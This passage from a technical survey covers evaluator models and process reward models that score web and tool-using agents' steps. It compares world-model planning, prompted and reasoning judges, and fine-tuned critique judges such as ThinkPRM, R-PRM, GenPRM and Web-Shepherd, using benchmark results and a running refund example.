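*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system that avoids this problem by having a language model predict what each action would do. Researchers call a model used this way a world model. The agent proposes several actions, and a prompt filters out the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then describes how the page would change after each remaining action. A second prompt, which warns that the prediction may be wrong, scores the predicted page on the same three-point scale. The agent carries out the action with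 the highest average score and repeats the process from the real page that results.

On a set of VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 17.6% of the time without planning, 23.6% with WebDreamer and 26.2% with tree search. A shopping task took 88 seconds without planning, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with tree search. On live websites, where tree search is impractical, WebDreamer raised the success rate on 100 tasks from 26% to 37%.

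Most of the gain seems to come from the predictions. When Gu and colleagues removed them and had the judge score the actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than with no planning. Predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one. The model tended to predict helpful next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option began to look promising.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, from September 2026, addresses a different weakness, which is that a prediction can be accurate but useless for choosing between actions, for example if it describes the parts of the page that stay the same. The paper therefore trains a world model with a matching game. The world model describes the result of one action. A second language model gets this description and two real pages, one reached by that action and one by another action from the same starting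 point. The world model gets a reward if the second model picks the right page.

The trained model's descriptions identified the right page 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the world model trained by Gu and colleagues. Descriptions from GPT-4o, which was not trained for this task, did no better than guessing, at 49.4%. This makes WebDreamer's gains with GPT-4o somewhat surprising. Perhaps GPT-4o's predictions help the judge assess consequences even when they miss the details that identify a page.

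Better predictions also improved judges that had not been trained as judges. On WebPRMBench, the best-of-N accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 42.8% to 54.7% when the model saw the predicted results of each action. On whole tasks in WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o completed 13.9% when it acted directly, 21.8% when it ranked five of its own proposals, and 28.5% when it also saw the predictions.

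Researchers are now also training the scorer. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) pairs a world model with a critic that estimates the value of the predicted result. In one of its text-based tasks, the agent has to make orange paint. The world model predicts that one action will produce the paint and bring the progress score to 50, while another will fail and leave it at 40. The environment prints this score after every step, so the critic has information that few real websites would provide.

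### How prompted judges do on WebPRMBench

Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench to test judges of web actions directly. Each of its 1,150 cases contains a task, a page, the history and five candidate actions. The right actions come from successful runs that annotators checked and, if needed, shortened to remove detours. Various language models proposed the alternatives, and the researchers used rules and manual checks to remove any that might also work.

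The last column below shows each judge's pairwise accuracy to the fourth power, which is the best-of-N accuracy it would have if its four comparisons in a case were independent.

| Prompted judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Best-of-N if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 60.3% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 56.9% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 82.1% | 65.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.8% | 59.7% | 45% |
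| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.7% | 61.0% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.7% | 52.6% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 42.8% | 36% |

Every judge scores higher than the figure in the last column, so the errors cluster in hard cases. A judge that misunderstands a page will often prefer several wrong actions to the right one. GPT-4o-mini got about 0.69 comparisons wrong per case and failed 43% of cases, or 1.6 errors per failed case. GPT-5 made slightly more errors overall but averaged about 2.1 per failed case, so it failed fewer cases. Pairwise accuracy therefore ranks GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5, although GPT-5 finds the right action more often.

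The averages give equal weight to four sources of very different sizes. AssistantBench has only 30 cases, while Mind2Web has 707. GPT-4o-mini did unusually well on AssistantBench. It found the right action in 595 of all 1,150 cases, which is 51.7% when every case counts equally.

Despite these accuracies, the judges helped little in search. Zhang and colleagues had an agent propose five actions per step on WebArena-Lite and used GPT-4o-mini to choose among them. The success rate rose from 23.5% to 24.5% when GPT-4o-mini was also the agent, and from 31.9% to 33.0% when GPT-4o was. With GPT-4o as the agent, success fell from 56% to 40% on GitLab tasks but rose from 29% to 42% on Reddit tasks.

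The one-point gain is weak evidence against prompted judges in general. Zhang and colleagues took the figures without search from the *Web-Shepherd* paper instead of rerunning the agent in their own setup. The nearly eight-point gain from GPT-4o's ranking in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* came from a comparison within one setup, but with a stronger judge, so the two results don't show how much of the difference between the gains comes from the judge model.

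### Newer judges

The prompted judges in the table are now well behind the best models. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reprints many of their scores instead of testing newer judges, whose results come from other benchmarks.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting scored 97.0% at identifying which subgoal a step was aimed at, compared with 98.4% for people. It was within 3.3 points of them at telling whether a subgoal was complete. Both tasks are probably easier than estimating step value, because the evidence is often already on the screen.

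*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses +1, 0 and −1 labels much like those in AgentProcessBench. GPT-5.5 agreed most with the human labels, followed by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse, and the paper concludes that smaller models aren't yet good enough to score steps.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model judges to decide where an agent needs more practice. At each point in a successful run, the agent proposes several actions and a judge marks each one right or wrong. The system returns to points with many wrong proposals and lets the agent try again, which produces new mistakes to learn from. The judge of plans agreed with human annotators 88.7% of the time, and a second judge, which checks whether actions worked as intended, agreed with them 90.6% of the time. If most of the steps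 are right, though, a judge can have high raw agreement even when it marks too many wrong steps as right.

### When prompting is the better choice

Prompting suits a developer who has few labels or whose rules change often. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, the developer can edit one line of the prompt, whereas a trained judge might need new examples. A prompted judge can also improve when its developer switches to a better model. On WebPRMBench, moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 added almost nine points of best-of-N accuracy without any new labels.

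The price of each call is the most obvious drawback. The search by Koh and colleagues can need 20 samples for each of 20 pages, or 400 written judgments, before the agent commits to an action. Each set of 20 samples cost about half as much as having the agent propose actions, because the agent's prompt was longer. A smaller model can sometimes reduce the cost. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting slightly outperformed Sol at a medium setting and cost 22% less.

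Results also depend on how the developer presents the evidence. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges of whole attempts at computer tasks, with either a direct prompt or tools for inspecting the run. With tools, GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6% to 80.9%, while Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. A prompt or setup that works well for one model therefore needs retesting before a developer uses it with another.

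A vendor can also change or withdraw its model, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. It can restrict the settings too. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) turned off random sampling for most of its judges, but the interface for the GPT-5 family didn't allow this. Open-weight models avoid these problems, and on easy judgments they can be just as good. In *TimeWarp* (2026), the open-weight Gemma-4 12B agreed with GPT-5.1 on 99.74% of verdicts. Those judges only checked whether a final answer matched a reference answer, which is much easier than judging whether an unfinished task is going well.

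## Reasoning models that deliberate before they score

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a program can check. A reasoning model can judge steps without being trained for that task, using much the same prompt as an ordinary model, but it can recompute a result, check a claim against an earlier observation and revise its assessment before it gives a verdict.

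Suppose the kettle's order record shows "ordered 28/04, delivered 04/05". Today is May 20, and the shop gives refunds for 30 days. The agent reads 04/05 as April 5 and tells the customer that the kettle arrived 45 days ago. A judge that checks only the arithmetic finds nothing wrong, because April 5 was 45 days ago. A reasoning judge can do the same subtraction, return to the record, infer from 28/04 that the day comes first, and work out that the kettle arrived on May 4. An ordinary model could write the same correction, but it has had less training in rechecking its own work.

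More thought can't supply missing evidence, however. No amount of it reveals whether a ticket search that hasn't run yet will find anything.

### What AgentProcessBench tests

AgentProcessBench, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, allows a comparison of the same judges with thinking off and on. It uses 50 tasks from each of four older benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and GAIA research questions require web search and files. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, and τ²-Bench has customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's rules. Five agents, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task, producing 1,000 trajectories.

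As in the refund example, each step gets +1, 0 or −1, and an error carries over to the later steps that depend on it. A sensible request for a web page that turns out to be missing gets 0, while repeating a failed action unchanged gets −1.

Two experts labeled each trajectory separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. They settled the remaining cases by discussion. The experts could consult labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. A different group relabeled 100 trajectories without this help and matched the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was small, though the lower agreement means there may have been some. The 84.1% figure also suggests a practical ceiling for judges, because a judge that scores in the mid-80s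 disagrees with the labels about as often as a new group of people does.

Each judge reads the complete trajectory and labels all the steps in one reply. Every judge is prompted to analyze each step in writing before giving the labels, whether thinking is on or off. Turning thinking on therefore adds a long chain of thought to this written analysis. The labels cover correctness and progress, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can estimate the chance of success.

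### The same judges with thinking off and on

| Judge | Step accuracy, off → on | First-error accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% → 58.8% | 38.9% → 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% → 63.2% | 40.7% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9% → 60.0% | 44.4% → 44.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0% → 68.5% | 43.9% → 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% → 71.0% | 58.3% → 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% → 72.8% | 55.2% → 59.6% |
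| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% → 75.9% | 56.8% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% → 81.6% | 55.0% → 65.8% |

The two "2507" rows compare separately released thinking and non-thinking models, and Gemini's "off" setting uses minimal thinking. Step accuracy rose in all eight pairs, by 0.9 to 6.1 points. First-error accuracy rose in six, and each first-error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The gains differ more by task than by judge. Averaged over the eight pairs, thinking changed step accuracy by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, +1.3 on BFCL, +3.9 on GAIA and +4.4 on τ²-Bench, where every judge improved. Run length can't fully explain these differences. HotpotQA has the shortest runs, with 5.2 steps in the average failed attempt, compared with 15.8 on τ²-Bench, but thinking helped less on BFCL than on GAIA even though BFCL runs are longer.

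GPT-5.2 is an exception. GPT-5.2-Chat, which is tuned for conversation, reached 74.8% step accuracy without thinking, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.2-Thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tuning helps with dialogue. Consistent with this, Chat's lead comes from the two multi-turn benchmarks, while the thinking version is slightly ahead on HotpotQA and GAIA.

The tuning doesn't explain the result on BFCL, though. There, the regular GPT-5.2 scored 71.6% without thinking, the same as Chat, but only 64.9% with thinking. One possible reason is overthinking, which Fan and colleagues list among the common errors of judges. An overthinking judge marks a correct step as wrong because it reads too much into a rule or assumes a constraint that nobody set. This would lower scores the most on BFCL, which has the highest share of correct steps. But Fan and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.2's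 extra errors were of this kind, and the other large models improved on BFCL with thinking.

### First errors and neutral steps

A judge can label most steps correctly and still miss the first error. If an agent makes a mistake at step 6 of a 15-step run and never corrects it, a judge that starts marking −1 at step 7 gets 14 of the 15 labels right but scores zero for locating the first error in that run.

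Judges did worse on long runs, losing 4 to 13 points of step accuracy and 11 to 22 points of first-error accuracy on the longest quarter of the trajectories. Gemini 3 Flash dropped sharply without thinking but held up fairly well with it. Thinking raised its first-error accuracy from 40.8% to 64.0% on BFCL, but only from 70.0% to 70.4% on HotpotQA. These figures fit the idea that a longer chain of thought helps a judge trace a late failure back to an early decision.

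Some of the remaining misses may be disagreements about which step contains the error. *AgentAtlas* (2026), which also tests whether models can find the critical mistake in a run, reports much higher accuracy when it accepts answers that are off by one step. The paper suggests that some models choose the observation that reveals the error, while the labels mark the decision that caused it. AgentProcessBench labels only the agent's own messages, which should prevent some of this confusion, but a judge can still choose a later message where the mistake becomes obvious.

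Neutral steps remain hard to judge even for reasoning models. Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking both give +1 too often, the Qwen model especially. Both do worst on neutral steps, and their mistake there is usually to mark the step +1. Neutral steps make up only 3% to 10% of the steps in each group of runs, so a judge can get many of them wrong and still have good step accuracy.

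Later steps often show whether a search was useful, so *GPRM* (2026) has its judge ask whether later steps make reasonable use of the current one, whether the step still serves the goal, and whether it is correct in itself. To guide a search with such a judge, a developer has to complete every candidate into a full attempt before scoring it. MONA's rule against scoring a step by what follows also excludes this kind of judge as a source of approval. AgentProcessBench's prompt includes the whole run but tells the judge to ignore hindsight, which requires it to disregard evidence it has already read.

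### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also used the judges to pick the best of eight attempts at GAIA tasks. They compared three rules, among others:

- **Outcome:** take the first attempt that the judge predicts to be successful.
- **Steps:** take the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps.
- **Both:** filter the attempts by predicted outcome, then choose among the rest by their step labels.

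| Judge | Outcome | Steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking off | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking on | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Although the paper calls the models in these rows generators, they appear to be judging the same attempts. Every row has the same upper limit, and the paper repeats some of the figures elsewhere under "step evaluator". Taking the most common answer gives 49.1%, and a perfect judge would reach 77.4%.

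Thinking raised DeepSeek's result under the combined rule by 15 points, even though it slightly lowered the model's step accuracy on GAIA, from 61.8% to 60.2%. Choices can evidently improve without more accurate step labels on average. However, all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 53, so the test probably had 53 tasks. Each rate would then have a standard error of nearly 7 points, and the 15-point gain would be eight tasks.

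The gain from thinking also depended on the error-propagation rule. When the judges scored each step independently, DeepSeek fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with thinking and rose from 49.1% to 52.8% without thinking, which eliminated the gain. Fan and colleagues infer that the rule helps judges that can reliably follow the consequences of an error. That makes sense, because a weaker judge that wrongly marks an early step −1 would also penalize every step after it. But the evidence is weak because there were so few tasks.

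### When a reasoning judge gives no usable verdict

Early open-weight reasoning models often failed in a more basic way. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted four of them to check solutions from the two hardest problem sets in ProcessBench. The scores below are F1 scores on the OlympiadBench problems, where random answers would get 39.1. They aren't comparable with first-error scores, because under the main prompt the models had to critique every step and then give a yes or no on the whole solution.

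| Judge | F1 score | Outputs with no usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% |

Some outputs had no usable verdict because the model tried to solve the problem itself and gave its answer in the wrong format. In others, the model got stuck in a loop or ran out of tokens. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model checked a solution about a continued fraction and correctly found a mistake in step 6. Although that was enough for a verdict, it went on to solve the problem itself. It correctly got √2, but then made a faulty numerical estimate of 2.414 and spent the rest of the printed output trying to reconcile the two numbers.

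This judge's correct outputs were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while its wrong ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000, near the limit. Hard problems probably lead to both long deliberation and mistakes, so this pattern doesn't prove that one causes the other.

Unusable outputs weren't the only problem, since QwQ-32B-Preview had the fewest of them but scored far below the 14-billion-parameter model. In another example, the smaller model expressed doubts about several steps of a flawed solution but approved it "with some reservations".

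Changing a few words of the prompt could also move the score by 3 to 4 points, and changing the form of the question had a much larger effect. QwQ scored 50.6 with the main prompt, 65.4 when it had to look for the first wrong step, and 40.1 when it had to label every step. A judge of step value needs something like the last format, where QwQ scored lowest. A short round of fine-tuning greatly reduced the unusable outputs of the three smaller models.

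A judge that labels many steps in one chain of thought is also more likely to call a step wrong once it has called an earlier one wrong. Khalifa and colleagues saw this even in their fine-tuned judge. Under AgentProcessBench's propagation rule, this tendency often produces the right label, but not after a recovery such as step 4 of the refund run.

Newer judges are more dependable. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports no invalid outputs from GPT-5.6 with reasoning, though the task was only to compare or score whole answers. Small models can still run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,000, Qwen3.5-4B failed to finish thinking in 26% to 63% of its judgments, depending on the test, and the program had to cut it off and force a verdict. On a test of instruction following, those forced verdicts were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% when the model finished thinking.

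### Evidence from judging whole answers

More studies compare judges with and without thinking on whole answers than on single steps. The whole-answer results apply only indirectly to step value, because a judge scoring a complete answer has no remaining steps to predict.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small Qwen3 models pick the better of two answers. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions. On ordinary chat, where it already scored 95.1%, the gain was one point. Thinking generally took 1.3 to 2.9 times as much computation, and 4.3 times for the smallest model on reasoning questions. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took 7 to 10 times as much and usually helped less.

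Safety was the exception. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no thinking, but only 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. Thinking is a poor substitute for telling the judge the rules, which matters for any agent that has to follow a shop's refund policy.

Subramanian's tests include a larger and more recent model:

| Test | GPT-5.6, off → on | Qwen3.5-4B, off → on |
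|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench: which answer is correct? | 84.4% → 93.1% | 65.6% → 84.0% |
| LLMBar: which answer follows the instructions? | 87.8% → 89.6% | 67.3% → 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2: which of four answers is best? | 82.7% → 87.8% | 72.3% → 85.0% |

Thinking also made GPT-5.6 more consistent. Swapping the order of the two answers in JudgeBench changed its verdict in 9.7% of cases without thinking and 1.4% with it. Thinking helped little when GPT-5.6 assessed whole runs by web agents. The chance that it rated a random successful run above a random failed one rose only from 90.7% to 91.8%.

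Thinking before judging helped larger models little in *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which has models compare answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time. With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 13.8 points when judging reasoning and 6.5 when judging open-ended answers. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 2.5 points on reasoning and lost 0.6 on open-ended answers. InternVL3.5, another model family, improved by a few points at 8 billion parameters and got slightly worse at 38 billion.

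### When deliberation helps

Several explanations for these results are probably each partly true. The simplest is that thinking helps when the judge has something to work out. This fits the finding that GPT-5.6 gained more on correctness than on instruction following, and the larger gains on reasoning questions in *Multi-Crit*. It would also explain why every judge improved on τ²-Bench, where the judge can compare each step with written rules and earlier messages.

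Another explanation is that stronger models already do most of the necessary checking without extra thought. *Multi-Crit* supports this, but in AgentProcessBench, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained more from thinking than Qwen3-4B, a much less capable model.

Part of the variation may come from whether judges write out their reasoning when thinking is off. Subramanian allowed the non-thinking judges to output only a verdict and a probability, so judges could reason in writing only when thinking was on. In AgentProcessBench and *Multi-Crit*, the non-thinking judges wrote an analysis first. That leaves less for thinking to add, and large models did gain less from it there. The tasks also differ, so we can't separate the two effects by comparing these studies.

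Step-level results for the models of late 2026 don't settle the matter. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* ranks newer judges, including GPT-5.5, but doesn't compare each one with thinking off and on. *CXBench* (2026) uses a more recent judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scores whole runs on whether a customer-service agent followed the required process. The judge agreed with an expert on 106 of 120 runs, but the expert failed 10 of the 33 runs that it passed. These errors resemble the leniency that Fan and colleagues found in older judges. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a set of 720 runs left 92% of the verdicts unchanged, although fixed rules decide some of those verdicts whichever model is the judge.

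Agent runs may also offer less to check than mathematics does. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, without taking any clearly invalid step. If the refund agent never asks whether the customer would rather have a new kettle, each of its steps can be valid even though the run fails. A judge that rereads those steps more carefully will still overlook the problem unless it is also prompted to look for omissions.

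## Training a judge to write critiques from examples

Fine-tuning on a small set of good critiques can correct many faults of untrained reasoning judges, such as looping or solving the problem instead of judging it. Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM, a family of judges, this way on only 1,000 examples.

### The ThinkPRM recipe

The solutions and their human step labels come from PRM800K. The process works as follows:

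1. A teacher, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, critiques a solution step by step and gives each step a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It writes four such critiques per solution.
2. A program discards any critique that lacks a readable verdict, disagrees with a human label on any step, or is longer than 4,096 tokens.
3. The program stops once it has 1,000 critiques, about half of them for solutions with a wrong final answer.
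4. The judge trains to reproduce these critiques token by token.

The 1,000 critiques contain 8,099 step verdicts, 92% of them "correct", and average 1,037 tokens. Training minimizes the usual loss for language models:

−Σ log p(tᵢ | problem, solution, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the critique's i-th token. Every token has the same weight, whether it belongs to a verdict or to the reasoning before it.

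Khalifa and colleagues trained four judges this way. One was QwQ-32B-Preview, which learned from its own filtered critiques. Its training took 4.5 hours on a single A100 GPU using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

To score a solution, a program waits for the judge to finish its critique, adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as with a prompted judge. In a search, the judge reads the solution only up to the step being scored, so the score estimates whether everything so far is correct rather than the chance of success. In the refund run, the score could stay low after step 4 because step 3 is still wrong, even though the agent has recovered from it.

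### What 1,000 critiques achieved

These are the results on the OlympiadBench problems in ProcessBench, before and after fine-tuning:

| Base model | F1 score | Outputs with no usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

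The smaller models improved partly because they now finished their judgments. That can't explain QwQ's gain of 22.5 points, because its unusable outputs nearly doubled. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that LoRA suited this model poorly. The "before" scores also come from a prompt that wasn't the best available. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 when prompted to look for the first wrong step, which reduces its gain from 14.5 points to 9.6.

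For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained classifier PRMs from the same base models on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat them by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench and also did better on physics and coding problems. When the 1.5-billion-parameter judges guided a search on MATH problems, ThinkPRM led by about 5 points, or about five problems, since the test had only 100.

ThinkPRM used about 1% as many step labels as the classifier PRMs, not counting the labels on solutions for which no critique passed the filter. More importantly, this figure excludes the earlier training in which the base models learned to check calculations and revise conclusions. The classifiers started from the same models but couldn't use this ability in the same way, because they output a score without writing anything. The comparison is good evidence that critiques make better use of an existing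 reasoning model, but it doesn't show that 8,000 labels would be enough to train a judge from a weaker base.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Khalifa and colleagues also tried a filter that needs no step labels. It keeps a critique if the verdict on the last step matches whether the final answer is correct. This filter kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter, but the resulting judge was clearly worse at guiding a search.

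A likely reason is that bad critiques pass the final-answer filter too easily. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict on a nine-step solution would pass this filter half the time, but it would match all nine step labels only once in 512 tries.

Even the stricter filter checks only the verdicts. Suppose the teacher correctly rejects a refund 45 days after delivery, but explains that the shop gives refunds for 40 days when the limit is 30. The critique passes, and the judge trains on both the right verdict and the false rule. If it learns the rule, it will approve a refund after 35 days. On a solution without errors, the teacher can also approve every step without checking anything, and its critique will pass. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty critiques may remain in their data.

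The filter can also remove the most useful examples. If the teacher misses a certain kind of error in all four attempts, no critique of that error enters the training set. The length limit probably removes some hard problems too. Still, a judge can outperform its teacher, because the human labels eliminate many of the teacher's mistakes. QwQ, for example, improved after training on its own critiques.

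### Other kinds of critique

Several projects use the same basic method but change what the critique contains. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) organizes it under fixed headings, and *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds code that tests the step. *Web-Shepherd* uses a checklist of subgoals for web agents. *SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web.

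| Judge | What it writes | Teacher | What decides which examples to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM | A check of every step in one chain of thought | QwQ-32B-Preview | Human step labels and length |
| R-PRM | An analysis of one step under fixed headings | Llama-3.3-70B | Human step labels |
| GenPRM | An analysis of each step, with code and its output | QwQ-32B | Rollout labels |
| Web-Shepherd | Feedback on an action, then the status of each subgoal | GPT-4o, for the checklists | Expert actions, plus rules for choosing rejected ones |
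| SRR-Judge | An explanation, a rating from 1 to 5 and an improved step | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Whether the final answer was right |

### R-PRM: learning from rejected analyses too

R-PRM's headings cover the earlier steps, the purpose of the current step, the source of its data, its consistency with what came before, and its calculations. In one example, the problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that stops being prime when its digits are reversed. The solution skips 19 and considers 23. The calculation for 23 is correct, so two classifier PRMs gave the step scores of 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM went back to the skipped number and scored the step 0.05. (The answer is 19, because 91 = 7 × 13.)

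She and colleagues began by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 289,000 analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels. They then used the analyses with wrong verdicts as well. They formed 269,000 pairs, each with one analysis that reached the right verdict (w) and one that didn't (l), and applied direct preference optimization:

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

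π is the probability that the judge in training assigns to the whole analysis, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and β is a scaling constant. The loss is the same pairwise loss used for demonstrations, with β log(π/π₀) as the score, and the method needs no new labels.

The table shows ProcessBench results averaged over the four problem sets:

| Judge | Flawed solutions | Error-free solutions | Score |
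|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier PRM trained on PRM800K | 41.7% | 89.7% | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, fine-tuning only | 53.8% | 83.4% | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, with preference training | 64.7% | 77.2% | 70.4 |

She and colleagues give the classifier's average as 58.5, but its four scores average 56.5, so they slightly understate R-PRM's lead. The lead comes entirely from finding more errors, but R-PRM also rejects more error-free solutions, including about a third of those in the Omni-MATH set. An agent trained on such a judge's scores would more often lose credit for good steps. R-PRM's results also come from averaging ten analyses per step, which the classifier can't do.

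R-PRM needed much more data than ThinkPRM to outperform a classifier. With 12,800 one-step examples it scored 52.6, still below the classifier, and it moved ahead at 64,000. The two used different teachers and formats, but R-PRM's base model, unlike ThinkPRM's, wasn't a reasoning model, which suggests that ThinkPRM's label efficiency may come largely from its base models.

### GenPRM: running code to check a step

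For each step, GenPRM's teacher writes an analysis and then a short program to test it. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text before the teacher continues. If the output contradicts the analysis, the teacher reconsiders until the two agree. The trained judge can use code in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues used no human labels. They labeled steps by the ratio rule, counting a step as good if it kept at least 80% of the previous success rate. They discarded a whole solution if the teacher's verdict on any step disagreed with its label. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

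That number understates the computation the method required, because every step needed between 32 and 128 rollouts, including the steps in solutions that Zhao and colleagues later discarded. If the original set of roughly 47,000 solutions averaged eight steps each, with 64 rollouts per step, labeling them took about 24 million rollouts.

The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a judge trained on the same labels without critiques. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. When Zhao and colleagues averaged eight critiques per step, judges trained on code alone scored 69.6, those trained on analysis alone scored 78.8, and the full method scored 80.5. Code can check whether 45 days is more than 30, but it can't judge whether searching old tickets is worthwhile.

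The labeling rule had a similar effect to the one in *StepWiser*. The above-zero rule scored 73.2, two points below the ratio rule. Requiring that the success rate not fall at all gave an even lower score, 72.3, probably because of noise in the rollouts.

### Web-Shepherd: scoring actions against a checklist

Web-Shepherd starts by turning the user's request into a short list of subgoals. For the refund, these might be to find the order, confirm that the kettle qualifies and send the money. The judge then reads each proposed action, writes a paragraph of feedback, and marks every subgoal "yes", "in progress" or "no". The score is

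(1/L) × Σ [p(yes) + 0.5 × p(in progress)]

where L is the number of subgoals and the sum runs over all of them. If the three subgoals contribute 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05, the action scores 1.60 / 3 = 0.53.

With one critique per action, the 3-billion-parameter judge picked the right action 77.0% of the time when the program used the probabilities, compared with 60.7% when it used only the labels that the judge wrote, which produce more ties.

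The score estimates how much of the task is finished, which is only a rough guide to step value. An agent that has completed two of three subgoals scores about 0.67 whether the last one is easy or impossible. A harmful action that no subgoal covers, such as deleting the customer's address, might not lower the score.

To make the training data, annotators wrote and completed 851 tasks on 50 websites. GPT-4o wrote the checklists after seeing the expert's run. Other models proposed alternatives to the expert's actions, and rules removed those that seemed equally good, leaving 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 preferred ones.

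*Web-Shepherd* tests judges on 776 cases, each with one preferred action and four rejected ones. The table shows best-of-N accuracy, averaged over the four groups of cases:

| Judge | No checklist | Generated checklist | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.6% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | – | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | – | 81.9% | 86.1% |

The reference checklists come with the benchmark, so the middle column is closer to normal use. In that column, a checklist barely helped GPT-4o, while the trained judges kept most of their accuracy. GPT-4o's scores may be low partly because it rated each action separately. It reached 60.3% on the similar WebPRMBench, where it compared actions in pairs.

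The trained judge also helped on whole tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite rose from 23.6% to 34.5% when the larger Web-Shepherd model chose among five proposed actions. When GPT-4o-mini chose among them using a checklist, the rate was 24.2%.

Some of Web-Shepherd's errors came from the checklist, which could include a filter or a reviews page that the website didn't have. Others came from poor foresight. In one case, the judge gave a low score to scrolling down the page, although scrolling would have revealed the save button that the agent needed.

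### SRR-Judge: rating and rewriting searches

SRR-Judge is trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings of search agents' steps. Each rating is the majority vote of five attempts. Zhang and colleagues had no human step labels. They discarded runs whose average rating conflicted with whether the final answer was right, but this check provides little evidence about any single step.

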